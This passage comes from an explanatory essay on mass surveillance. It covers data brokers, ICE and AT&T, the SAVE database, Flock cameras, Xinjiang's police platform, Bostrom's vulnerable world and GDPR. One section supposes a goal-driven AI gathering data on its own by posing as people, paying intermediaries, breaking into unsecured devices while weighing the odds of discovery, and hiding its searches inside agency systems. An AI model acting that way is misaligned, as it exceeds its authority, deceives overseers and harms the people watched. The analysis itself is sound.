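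The Challenge tested only six outcomes, which may have been unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 484 outcomes for the same families, from breakfast habits to household income, training up to 15,160 models for each. Some outcomes were much more predictable than others, but most were not very predictable, and even on the easiest ones the elaborate models usually did little better than a very simple method. These results are provisional because the researchers have so far used only half the families and are keeping the rest for a final check. They also used standard machine-learning methods, not language models, so a newer system might do better. But their models did about as well as the Challenge's winners, which suggests that the data are at least part of the problem.

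Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the data had missed. Their paper, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, separates two sources of error. One is *learning error*, which arises because a model has seen too few cases to work out what the facts imply. With 12,942 facts about each child, there are more possible combinations than people who have ever lived. A system that observed a billion people would have less learning error than one that observed a few thousand families.

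*Irreducible error* remains even for a perfect model, because children who look identical in the data turn out differently. One girl, whom the researchers call Lola, did better at school than the best model predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready each morning. The survey had not recorded the neighbour. Another girl, Hennessey, answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option, when the two in fact fought physically. Pervasive observation could reduce this kind of error. A doorbell camera could have recorded Lola's neighbour, and a smart speaker might have picked up Hennessey's fights.

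It could not have helped with Bella. The data covered her first nine years, and her father died unexpectedly after that. Her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) gives a general reason for the weak results: a long gap between the data and the outcome leaves room for chance events, which lower the best score any method could reach.

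Continuous observation can shorten the gap. A boy called Charles got poor grades one term because he had moved his online schoolwork to the basement, where he played video games. Nobody could have known that when he was nine, but a system that monitored his computer could have noticed within a day. Such monitoring makes up for poor foresight, and it gives whoever controls the system a good deal of power even if they can't predict what people will do. Police who receive Nora's position every two minutes can stop her car on Friday without predicting where she will be.

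## How could one system gain access to so many sources?

Nora's carmaker, phone company, electricity supplier and neighbours each hold part of her Tuesday, and none of them can see what the others have. An observer who wants the whole day needs a way to reach each holder. Five routes already exist:

- buying records from *data brokers*, companies that buy, combine and sell records about people
- legal orders that compel a company to hand records over
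- sharing agreements between public agencies
- permissions that users give to AI assistants
- devices that nobody has secured.

If every pair of data holders made a separate arrangement, ten holders would need 45 arrangements and a thousand would need 499,500. With a central hub, each holder needs only one. Large-scale data sharing therefore usually goes through a hub, such as a broker, a government database or a supplier whose customers all use the same software.

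### Total Information Awareness

The best-known plan for such a hub came from the Pentagon. In January 2002, four months after the 11 September attacks, its research agency DARPA set up an Information Awareness Office under a retired admiral, John Poindexter. The office's project, Total Information Awareness (TIA), was meant to find terrorists from the traces they left in financial, telephone, travel and other records.

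The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* describes 16 research efforts, at least eight of which were meant to contribute to the Total Information Awareness system. One of them, Genisys, would let analysts search old and new databases together. Others would recognise people at a distance by their face or gait, translate foreign speech and text, and trace links between people, places and organisations. DARPA requested $137.5 million for its whole Information Awareness Office in 2003, of which only $10 million was for combining the parts into one system. DARPA hoped to have a prototype in three to five years.

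The Congressional Research Service doubted that DARPA could easily combine the databases, because it would have to get access to them, correct their errors, make them compatible and cope with many false leads. Joining databases could also multiply their errors. DARPA tested its tools on invented data and on intelligence records the government could already lawfully use, so nobody found out how well TIA would have worked on the records of a whole population.

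In February 2003 Congress threatened to cut off funding unless it received a detailed report by May. In September it ended the funding and told DARPA to close the office immediately. The Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003) sets out the ban, which also covered any successor programme, and its exceptions. Four of the office's projects could continue at DARPA. A classified annex also authorised "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign counterterrorism intelligence. Agencies could use these tools only abroad or against people who were not American citizens.

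Congress stopped the hub but allowed some of the research behind it to continue. It acted before the system held the public's records, so there was little to dismantle.

### Buying a phone's movements

Many phone apps contain code from advertising and data companies that collects the phone's location. When an app has space for an advert, it may also send the location and the phone's advertising identifier to an exchange where advertisers bid for the space. Brokers gather and sell these records. An investigator using a product called Webloc can choose a place and a time, see which phones were there, and follow them to other places.

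US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) ran a trial to see whether advertising identifiers could reveal people's movements, according to Biometric Update's *DHS quietly built pathway to track Americans through advertising data economy*. Cox (2026) reported in *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements* that the internal document describing the trial was the first proof that CBP had used location data from the advertising industry.

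Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, stopped buying such data in 2023 after an investigation by its department's inspector general. In 2025 it signed a contract that included Webloc licences. Common Dreams' *Democratic Lawmakers Demand Probe Into DHS Warrantless Location Tracking* reports that 72 members of Congress asked in March 2026 for a new investigation, and that ICE had cancelled a briefing on the subject the day before it was due.

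The clearest figures come from a smaller customer, the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which told congressional staff that it had run 341 Webloc searches. Of these, 222 were tied to active cases, 64 concerned violent crime and 55 were for training or demonstrations. One search can return every recorded phone in an area, so the searches may have covered far more than 341 people. ATF then cancelled the contract, saying the product had not met its needs, according to Biometric Update's *ATF drops AdTech surveillance tool as ICE eyes commercial location data*.

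Bought location data has gaps because it covers only phones with apps that pass on their location, and people can refuse to let apps access it. The law is also unsettled on whether agencies may buy records that they would need a warrant to demand from a phone company. Outsiders can seldom tell how much agencies buy. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published its first report on the intelligence agencies' purchases in September 2026. Sherman (2026) argues in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* that Congress should require similar openness from federal law-enforcement agencies.

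### Ordering a company to hand over records

A legal order can give access to records that are not for sale. Phone company records are among the most useful because they cover every customer, whatever apps the customer has installed. Bot Mutiny's *ICE Pays AT&T for Raw Data and Analysts, 404 Media Reports* (2026) describes an internal ICE document obtained by the news site 404 Media. The document shows that ICE is paying AT&T, one of America's largest phone companies, for access to its "raw data and analytical services". AT&T says it provides information under valid legal orders, so this case combines legal compulsion with payment.

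The payments run to millions of dollars. ICE wrote in the document that demand had risen in the 2025 fiscal year and that it expected a further significant increase. It blacked out the list of investigations the data would support, so the public cannot tell how many people those investigations concern.

ICE also said it could not use another supplier because only AT&T can access AT&T's raw data, and ICE relies on the company's analysts to format the data and interpret it correctly. Without them, ICE wrote, "the capability will be lost". Even with all the legal powers it needs, an agency may depend on a few people who understand the records.

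### Joining federal databases

Government departments already hold records on nearly everyone, and an agreement between two departments can be enough to link their records. The Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) programme originally let agencies check the immigration status of people who applied for public benefits. According to The New Republic's *Supreme Court Hands Trump Huge Win in Quest to Make Voting Harder*, it queried other federal databases and had none of its own.

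In March 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to expand SAVE so that states could check their voters' citizenship. The new version, which began on 22 May, drew on Social Security records and so included people born in the United States. States could submit long lists of names at once. The New Republic reports that the administration also brought in criminal records, addresses, driving-licence data and passport databases. Combining these records required no new sensors or advanced AI, because a Social Security number can be used to match a person's records across databases.

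States used the expanded system to check more than 67 million registered voters, according to Democracy Docket's *appeals court rejects bid to revive DHS voter purge database*. In Texas it flagged 2,724 people as potential noncitizens, and county officials have since confirmed that at least 578 of them, or 21 per cent, are citizens. That share is high because noncitizens on the rolls are so rare, even though only about one in 31,000 of Texas's roughly 18 million registered voters is known to have been wrongly flagged. Some naturalised citizens are at risk of being wrongly flagged because their Social Security records still list them as foreigners, an old mistake that was passed on to election officials when the databases were joined.

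The other obstacle is the law. On 22 June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled that the agencies had "haphazardly combined and repurposed the private information of millions of Americans", as MeriTalk's *Judge Blocks Trump Administration Expansion of SAVE Verification Database* reports. She set aside the new version of the SAVE database. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026) later noted that the government had conceded that the Social Security Act forbids disclosing these records to DHS. An appeals court refused to pause her ruling.

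*Supreme Court revives DHS use of flawed immigration database for voter purges* (Knutson, 2026) reports that on 25 September the Supreme Court paused the order blocking SAVE, with three justices dissenting. The pause lets the government use the system while the case continues, but does not settle whether the system is lawful. SAVE had been running for 13 months before a judge blocked it, whereas TIA's opponents stopped that program at the research stage.

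### Who can search a town's licence plates?

Flock Safety's licence-plate readers belong to thousands of separate customers, but those customers share a system. A police department that joins Flock's national network lets officers elsewhere search its records. Flock says each customer decides with whom to share its records. NPR's *Some cities are ditching license plate readers over immigration surveillance concerns* (2026) reports that many city officials found out only later how widely they were sharing data and that federal agencies, including the Border Patrol, had searched it.

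Federal agents can benefit from Flock without having an account. Stanley (2025) explains in *I’m Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock* that local officers have run national searches on ICE's behalf. In *Flock cameras provide ICE with new deportation tool*, Giaritelli (2026) counts more than 2,300 police departments that assist ICE, though not all of them necessarily share plate data.

Another way is through *hotlists*, lists of wanted vehicles that trigger instant police alerts. Maass (2026), in *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?*, highlights one called "Immigration Violator". According to La Nación's *¿Las cámaras Flock Safety ponen en riesgo a los migrantes?*, only ICE adds entries to it, and these can include plates linked to warrants ICE issued without a judge.

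Researchers at the University of Washington reported in October 2025 that the Border Patrol had back-door access to the networks of at least ten police departments in the state, none of which had authorised it. Josh Thomas, Flock's chief communications officer, told Abramsky that the company had never worked with ICE and that "there's no back door into the Flock Safety system." Police analysts suggested that individual officers had probably passed the information on illegally.

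Even if Flock has no contract with ICE and no backdoor for it, its customers' data could still reach the agency through local officers and hotlists. But customers' choices do not explain everything, since La Nación reports that Flock itself ran a trial with federal agencies in 2025. Flock said the trial was for human trafficking and fentanyl cases, and cancelled it after questions about its scope.

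Outside agencies can search even a single city's data hundreds or thousands of times. A public broadcaster found that other agencies had used data from El Cajon, California, in at least 550 immigration-related searches in nine months, and California's attorney general sued the city over its data sharing. Dayton, Ohio, switched off and covered its cameras in May 2026 after an internal review found thousands of outside searches related to immigration, which broke the city's rules.

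Towns can withdraw from the network, and dozens have. NPR reports that Flagstaff, Arizona, first left the national and statewide networks and shared only with two local agencies, then later gave up its cameras or its contract. When a town withdraws, its own cameras leave the network, but its residents' cars are still recorded when they drive through other towns that have them.

### Letting an assistant in

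An AI assistant can read private records if its user gives it permission. In 2025 OpenAI began letting people connect ChatGPT to their Gmail and Google Calendar accounts, so it could find a flight time or summarise a week's messages. A mailbox may contain receipts, medical appointments and years of conversations, most of which a camera or watch could not have recorded. That autumn OpenAI said ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, though only some of them will have connected a mailbox.

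These permissions also let assistants read messages from people who never gave permission. Suppose one person in five connects a mailbox, independently of everyone else. Assistants could then read 36 per cent of email conversations between two people and 89 per cent of those among ten, because access to any one participant's mailbox is enough.

No single session would normally have access to all of that. Each session works for one user and cannot open another user's account, and users can withdraw their permission. But these barriers depend on the company that runs the assistant. It stores the digital keys to the connected accounts, so a change in its rules, a court order or a serious break-in could open many mailboxes at once.

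### Cameras open to anyone

Some cameras can be accessed without payment or permission. *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves*, published by 404 Media in December 2025, reported that at least 60 of Flock's Condor cameras were open to the internet without a password. Condors are designed to follow people and can automatically zoom in on faces. Anyone could watch the live video, download 30 days of footage, read the logs and change the settings.

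The technologist Benn Jordan discovered that some Flock Safety cameras were exposed, and he used their footage to identify particular people. A reporter stood under one of the cameras in Bakersfield, California, and watched himself on his phone. On a bicycle path in Georgia, one camera followed a man on rollerblades, who appeared on another minutes later. In WBUR's *Inside the AI surveillance state*, Jordan says that the number of exposed cameras found rose to nearly 70 and that some were still open. The OECD's *Flock Safety AI Cameras Exposed, Leading to Widespread Privacy Breaches* (2025) classifies the case as an incident that had already caused harm.

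Sixty cameras are about 0.05 per cent of the more than 120,000 devices Flock claims. An intruder also cannot choose which cameras are left unsecured, and may lose access to all of them when the owner finds out. Unsecured devices can therefore endanger the people in front of them and still be a poor way to observe a country.

### What could an AI reach on its own?

An institution can use all five routes, but some would be nearly closed to an AI acting on its own. Courts do not issue warrants to software, and the Social Security Administration does not sign agreements with it. The AI would have to act through a person or pretend to be one. Such deception can work. In 2022 Bloomberg reported that Apple and Meta had given customers' details to hackers who posed as police. Buying data would be easier, since an AI with money could pay a person or a company to act as the customer, but some brokers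 sell their most powerful tools mainly to governments.

An AI would not need legal standing to get into badly secured devices. Current AI systems can sometimes gain unauthorised access, as the OpenAI agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Breaking into devices belonging to thousands of owners would be risky, because the AI could be discovered. If each break-in had a 1 per cent chance of discovery, independently of the others, an AI would have a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 without discovery and less than a 1 per cent chance of completing 500. The risk would be lower if one flaw gave access to every camera of a popular model.

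An AI's operators might already have given it access to many sources, so it might not need to break in. ICE uses a Palantir app called ELITE that maps possible deportation targets and provides a dossier on each person, with a confidence score for their current address, according to Epstein (2026), in *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*. A knowledge-maximising AI installed in such a system would begin with records that an institution had bought, organised and shared. Its extra searches might look like ordinary work. An agency that joins databases to watch people would therefore also make it easier for an AI with its own goal to gather information.

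### How much protection does separation give?

Separate ownership protects people partly because records come in incompatible formats. AI greatly weakens this barrier. A language model can often work out what a column heading, a scanned form or an officer's note means, so software can do much of the conversion that would have occupied TIA's engineers. But the model cannot tell from the format alone that a Social Security record is out of date. Flock's customers have hardly any such barrier because they all use the same software, and only a sharing setting separates one town's records from another's. Flock also sells Nova, which searches video, police files, public documents and other sources together.

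Rivalry between data owners is harder for AI to overcome. AT&T has good reason to keep its call records from other phone companies, and more capable AI does not change that. But rivalry gives little protection against an outsider that can deal with each company separately, such as a government, which can pay some companies for their records and compel the rest to hand them over.

AI reduces only some of the costs of using so many sources. It has cut the labour of searching, but ICE still depends on AT&T's analysts, and someone still has to check whether a flagged voter is a citizen. AI doesn't make the data itself cheaper, and it may raise the price, since records are worth more to a buyer who can analyse them.

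Separation also protects some facts much better than others. Nora's car, her phone apps and her mobile network all record where she is, but only her watch records her heart rate. If an observer has a 50 per cent chance of accessing each source, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least one record of her location is 87.5 per cent, while the chance of getting her heart rate is still 50 per cent. An observer shut out of many databases may therefore know where most people are but learn little about their health or conversations.

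## What does constant observation do to a society, and could it be justified?

The belief that someone might be watching can change what people do, even if the observer cannot see everything. In the late 1700s the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a building that relied on this. According to *The Polyopticon* (Sherman, 2022), he took the idea from his brother Samuel, who organised a workplace for a Russian prince so that a few managers at its centre could supervise a large unskilled workforce.

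Bentham's *panopticon* is a ring of cells around a central tower. Light from behind shows the inmates in silhouette, lanterns are placed to hide the inspector's arrivals and departures, and speaking tubes let him address one cell while he watches the rest. Inmates cannot see each other or tell whether anyone is watching them. Bentham called this the inspector's "apparent omnipresence".

Suppose one inspector divides his time equally among 200 cells. If the inmates could see him, each could misbehave unobserved 99.5 per cent of the time, but if they can't, each faces a one-in-200 chance of being watched at any moment. They then do best to obey all the time if the punishment is more than 200 times as bad as the offence is attractive. Software could watch all 200 cells at once, so it wouldn't have to rely on the inmates' uncertainty about when they are being watched.

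In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), the French philosopher Michel Foucault treated the panopticon as a model of modern institutions, whose members come to enforce the rules on themselves. This works only on people who know that someone may be watching. A government that wants obedience therefore has a reason to advertise its cameras, whereas a knowledge-maximising AI would learn more by hiding them.

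Sherman considers the panopticon a faulty model for modern cities, where many separate systems observe people without a central tower. She is right that the records are spread among many holders, as Nora's ten record holders show. But people restrain themselves because of where they think a record might end up, so a shop camera can have the same effect as a tower if customers expect its footage to reach the police.

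### Do people hold back?

A *chilling effect* occurs when people give up something lawful because they fear the consequences of being observed. Researchers got a chance to measure one in June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic America's National Security Agency was collecting. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney examined monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism, such as car bombs and the Taliban, from January 2012 to August 2014. Views fell by 20 to 30 per cent after the revelations, depending on how he measured it. The economist Catherine Tucker and the privacy campaigner Alex Marthews found a fall of only a few per cent in Google searches that people thought might get them into trouble with the American government.

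Neither study could randomly assign people to hear about Snowden or not, and interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news. A randomised experiment gives firmer evidence that observation changes behaviour, though the behaviour was voting, which people approve of. Before a Michigan election in 2006, the political scientists Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer sent different letters to tens of thousands of households.

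| Letter | Turnout |
|---|---|
| None | 29.7% |
| Voting is your civic duty | 31.5% |
| The same, and researchers will check whether you vote | 32.2% |
| The same, and your neighbours will learn whether you voted | 37.8% |

Observation by unknown researchers added 0.7 percentage points to the effect of the plain letter, while the prospect of neighbours finding out added 6.3. People seem to care more about who will find out than about whether somebody is watching.

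The damage may also outlast the surveillance. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared places on either side of East Germany's internal district borders, where the number of Stasi informers changed abruptly. Decades after the Stasi was dissolved, people in the more heavily watched places trusted each other and their institutions less, earned less and were more often unemployed. However, the informers were colleagues and friends, and cameras may not reduce trust between neighbours in the same way.

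These studies make it likely that observation causes some self-restraint, but they provide little evidence of how large the effect would be in a society that records nearly everyone all the time. Nobody has measured what happens to people who grow up under such observation. They might get used to it, or they might never form the opinions they would otherwise have hidden.

### The police platform in Xinjiang

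The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) gathers information for the police in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China with about 12 million Uyghurs, most of them Muslim. According to Sania and colleagues, it combines biometric, medical and utility records with people's locations and digital communications, and connects to databases of second-hand cars. Cameras that feed the platform use software meant to recognise Uyghurs. Officials can also add a resident's religious activities to the platform, such as donating to a mosque or preaching without permission.

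Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a copy of the app that police in Xinjiang used. Its report *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) says the system flagged people who used an unusual amount of electricity, avoided their front door or let their phone drop off the network. None of these is a crime, and some could have ordinary causes, such as running an electric heater or letting a phone battery run out.

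Leaked police bulletins, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, show that the platform listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64 per cent, to what the bulletins call education and training, and detained another 706 as criminal suspects. The Chinese government says it ran vocational training centres to prevent terrorism. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity.

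The platform was much better at recording people than at assessing them. Sania and colleagues report that simple rules, rather than machine-learning predictions, determined who was detained, and that the indicators of criminality included changes in facial expression and skin pores. False alarms would have overwhelmed detectives looking for a few attackers, but they did not hinder authorities who were prepared to detain most of the people on the list.

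### Does the technology quell protest?

Xinjiang shows that a government can use AI to repress people, but not whether the technology itself affects a government's hold on power. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested this across China by comparing 9,267 reports of local protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with police contracts for facial recognition. One contract required a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

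Police bought more of the technology in the quarter after unrest. A rise of one standard deviation in unrest, about 18 events, preceded a rise of 0.2 standard deviations in purchases, or roughly 0.7 of a contract. The average prefecture (a unit below the province) signed 1.7 contracts a quarter.

A local slump might cause both protests and police spending, so the researchers also looked at unrest predicted by the weather. Thunder, for example, can affect whether people protest but gives the police no obvious reason to buy software. Purchases rose even more after this weather-related unrest, by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

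Beraja and colleagues then found that weather that usually favours unrest led to less unrest in prefectures whose police had already bought more AI. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, which suggests that the police systems were responsible. Police forces that bought more AI also went on to hire fewer officers and more people for skilled desk jobs.

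Their suppliers benefited too. Firms whose first contract followed unrest had produced about 49 per cent more software two years later, including products for ordinary businesses. Repression therefore helped to pay for better technology, some of which the police could then buy.

This is the best evidence so far that AI can strengthen an authoritarian government. However, the researchers counted unrest through news reports, so part of the apparent fall in unrest could be due to newspapers reporting less of it, although they cite evidence that Chinese censors have generally left local protests alone. They also say that AI is not the main reason for China's political stability.

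Newer work examines how such systems change after launch. Moscow introduced its face-recognition system, Sfera, as a convenient way to pay for the metro. By 2022, Sania and colleagues report, police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. They also arrested many past protesters just before major holidays, when no protest had begun. Passengers who agreed to pay by face could not refuse to let police use the system to identify them.

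### Ruling with fewer helpers

In the sixteenth century, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked where a tyrant, who has only two eyes of his own, gets "enough eyes to spy upon you". He answered that subjects lend the tyrant theirs, and that the tyrant falls if enough of them stop helping.

East Germany's collapse fits this account. In 1989 the Stasi had tens of thousands of officers and excellent files on the opposition. On 9 October some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces let them pass. The government had the information it needed but could no longer count on people to act on it.

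AI could reduce a ruler's dependence on helpers by doing the watching itself and by spotting officers who are losing their nerve. Having fewer helpers would also make secrets easier to keep. Suppose each person who knows about a planned round-up has a 1 per cent chance of warning the victims, independently of the others. The chance that nobody warns them is about 0.004 per cent if 1,000 people have to know, and about 90 per cent if only ten do.

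Tyranny might then last much longer than it has before. In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan noted that totalitarian governments have usually weakened when a leader died or when people could see that life was better abroad. Under a world government, people would have no foreign example to look to, and with good enough surveillance the government could identify doubters before they rose to the top. Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that such a government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, though he admitted that this was a guess.

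Repression also requires people to make arrests and guard prisoners. Xinjiang advertised about 100,000 security jobs in the year to mid-2017, while it was building up its surveillance. Until machines can do that work too, a ruler with AI needs fewer helpers but still needs some. The ruler also comes to depend on the engineers who run the system and on suppliers, who may refuse to take part.

Fear also makes the information less reliable. When everyone praises the leader because a microphone may be recording them, the recordings no longer show who means it. The economist Timur Kuran used this kind of concealment to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everybody, including the governments they overthrew. Sensors that track pulse or facial expression might give the ruler more information, but nobody has shown that these signals reveal someone's politics.

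### What cameras do about crime

Observation can also protect people from each other. Eric Piza, Brandon Welsh and colleagues (2019) combined 40 years of studies that compared places with and without security cameras. Crime fell by about 13 per cent more where there were cameras. The effect was largest in car parks, at 37 per cent, but the studies found no clear effect on violent crime. Cameras may deter thieves who plan ahead more than they deter people in a drunken fight, which would explain the difference.

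Cameras also help solve crimes they fail to prevent. The criminologist Matthew Ashby examined 251,195 crimes recorded on Britain's railways between 2011 and 2015. Investigators had footage in 45 per cent of cases and found it useful in 29 per cent. Railways have unusually many cameras, so the share is probably lower elsewhere.

A 13 per cent fall in crime is worth having, and it may easily justify the intrusion in a car park. The same evidence gives little support to recording everyone everywhere, because most of the benefit comes from particular places and from footage that police consult after a crime. Much wider observation would have to prevent something far worse than theft to be justified.

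### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom describes a danger that might be bad enough to justify constant observation. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but one may be black, an invention that destroys the civilisation that makes it unless that civilisation takes extraordinary precautions. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent things.

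The main example in his argument for surveillance is an imaginary history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

1. If technology keeps advancing, some discovery may make mass destruction this easy.
2. A few people would use it even at the cost of their own lives. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual".
3. Governments could not keep the discovery secret, remove the materials from circulation or deter people who are willing to die.
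4. So they would have to stop every attempt during its preparation, which means watching everybody closely enough to notice one.

He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would be over 8,300 people worldwide. He defines the devastation of civilisation as the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. If each person in the residual destroyed a city, the total damage would easily meet that definition.

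Bostrom estimates that persuading half of all would-be mass killers to change their minds would lower the risk from such attacks by only 5 or 10 per cent. He treats it as about equally likely that a new weapon would let one person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. With the deadliest weapons, a single attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe, so halving the number of attackers matters only in a narrow range of cases.

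Bostrom's "high-tech panopticon", which he gave deliberately Orwellian terms, illustrates how the necessary surveillance might work. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. Software interprets the wearer's movements and surroundings in real time. If it detects something suspicious, it sends the images to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until investigators need to see them, while other people and programs monitor the officers.

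He writes that watching everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world output if the system cost about $140 per person a year. For 8.3 billion people, that comes to $1.16 trillion. He adds that the system might save money by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime. But the $140 is what the cost might fall to, not an estimate of what the system would cost today.

Much would depend on how often the software raised false alarms. If it referred each person to an officer once a year, and each check took ten minutes, the world would need about 770,000 full-time officers. Daily referrals would require 280 million.

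Even a perfect panopticon would protect people only from individuals and small groups. It would not stop a government from striking first with a new weapon if it stood to gain, and Bostrom notes that stronger domestic control might make wars between states worse. It would also fail if one country refused to join, so he argues that the world would need a global authority able to compel every state.

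### Would the cure be worse?

Bostrom names many of the dangers himself. Despots could use the system to crush rebellions, and an intolerant majority could use it against anyone who lives or thinks differently. People who believed everything they did was recorded might become bland and guarded. A world government that adopted a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He also imagines an AI police force that could put down any resistance to a ruler, although he suspects that a ruler this secure would have less reason to kill people.

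His safeguards would have to work in practice, and comparable ones often haven't. American police officers must give a reason when they search Flock's licence-plate records, but Sania and colleagues cite investigations in which the reasons were too vague for an auditor to check. The Israeli army said that analysts verified the targets its Lavender system suggested in Gaza, but according to investigative reports, the analysts spent about 20 seconds on each and checked only that the target was male.

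Imprisoning innocent people could become official policy. Bostrom considers locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. Up to 99 of every 100 people imprisoned under this rule could be innocent. He expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

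A government might promise to build the surveillance system but leave it switched off until an emergency. Bostrom takes this idea seriously because a warning might come only hours or days ahead, too late to start building. He concedes that the system would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for use by anyone who gained control of it. He replies that building it carefully in calm times might prevent a rushed and worse version later, and that the design could require several independent parties to consent before anyone used it.

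The people who control such systems rarely dismantle them. Sania and colleagues compared six, and SlimmeCheck is the only one that officials are known to have formally abandoned. Amsterdam built it to detect welfare fraud and dropped it after audits found bias. Four of the other five are still expanding.

Less intrusive measures could protect against some of the same dangers. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need DNA synthesis machines, and laboratories handling dangerous germs could vet their staff. Bostrom supports starting with steps like these, and he mentions a version of the panopticon in which only people on a list would wear tags. He warns that targeted measures protect against only some possible inventions, and perhaps only for a while.

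In *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, Brewer (2022) questions the argument's premises and opposes worldwide real-time surveillance as things stand. One of her objections is that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This weakens the argument if an attack needs thousands of willing people, but less if it needs only one. Bostrom points out that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

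Bostrom claims only that his hypothesis is one reason in favour of surveillance, and that the reason is stronger the more likely the hypothesis is. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false, and he gives no overall verdict on surveillance. Readers often take him to be recommending the panopticon. A commenter corrected a critical essay, *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, on this point, and its author accepted the correction.

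Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 1 per cent chance of an invention that only the panopticon could contain, and a 10 per cent chance that the panopticon would lead to a lasting tyranny. Building it would make sense only if the devastation it prevented were more than ten times as bad as the tyranny, leaving aside its other effects. Nobody knows either probability, but targeted measures lower the first without raising the second much, so there is a good case for trying them all before building a system to watch everyone.

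### Letting everyone watch

The writer David Brin accepts that cameras will spread and asks who should see the pictures. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), he imagines two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police see the pictures, while in the other, any citizen can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters. Brin prefers the second city because officials who know the public can watch them are restrained in the same way as everyone else. Bentham similarly hoped that his panopticon would discipline its inspectors as well as its inmates.

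Phones already provide some of this observation. In May 2020 the Minneapolis police first described George Floyd's death as a medical incident during an arrest. A 17-year-old's phone video showed an officer kneeling on Floyd's neck, and a jury later convicted the officer of murder.

The security expert Bruce Schneier replied in 2008 that the same information is more useful to the side with more power. If a police officer and a driver show each other their identity cards, the officer can look up the driver's record and make an arrest, but the driver learns only a name. Video does not remove that difference. In 1991 a bystander filmed Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King, and the state jury that saw the film convicted none of them. When the Washington, D.C., police department randomly assigned body cameras among more than 2,000 officers, researchers detected no effect on the use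 of force or complaints.

Brin's proposal therefore needs courts, newspapers and elections that can punish officials for what the public sees. Where these work, public access to police records could expose much abuse. It would do less for Nora, because her neighbours and employer could then follow her to the clinic as easily as the police could. In Xinjiang, a resident who could watch the police through every camera would still have no court to take the footage to.

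## Which laws limit the collection and use of such data?

Laws can limit the collection of data, the state's power to demand it from whoever holds it, its sale, or its analysis by software. European law is strictest about collection. American law concentrates on demands by the state and does much less to limit sales, so an agency that needs a warrant to demand records of a person's movements may be able to buy them without one.

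### Collecting no more than the purpose needs

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. It covers most organisations that handle data about identifiable people in the EU, including foreign companies that sell to those people or monitor their behaviour. Under its principle of *purpose limitation*, organisations must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. Under *data minimisation*, they may collect and keep only the personal data they need for those purposes.

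Suppose Nora's garden centre were in Lyon and wanted to know how full its car park gets. A sensor that counts cars would be enough, so a camera that reads number plates would collect too much. If the centre already had cameras to deter thieves, it could not simply start using the footage to time its staff's breaks.

Data minimisation allows a company to collect more when its purpose is broad. If a company could give "understanding the universe" as its purpose, nearly every record would count as necessary. But a purpose that broad specifies very little, so a company running a knowledge-maximising AI would more likely break the rule that purposes must be specific. It might reply that it was doing scientific research, for which the GDPR allows more reuse of data, though only with safeguards.

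The GDPR applies to AI companies like any others, but regulators can find it hard to enforce abroad. Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a face-search service for police. The Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024 and said that earlier fines from other European regulators did not seem to have changed its conduct. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the GDPR did not apply to it.

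Police investigating crimes come under a separate EU directive with similar but looser principles. Householders are exempt from EU data protection law while they film only their own property. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that a home camera loses this exemption if it also films the street, as many video doorbells do.

### A camera over the bicycle racks

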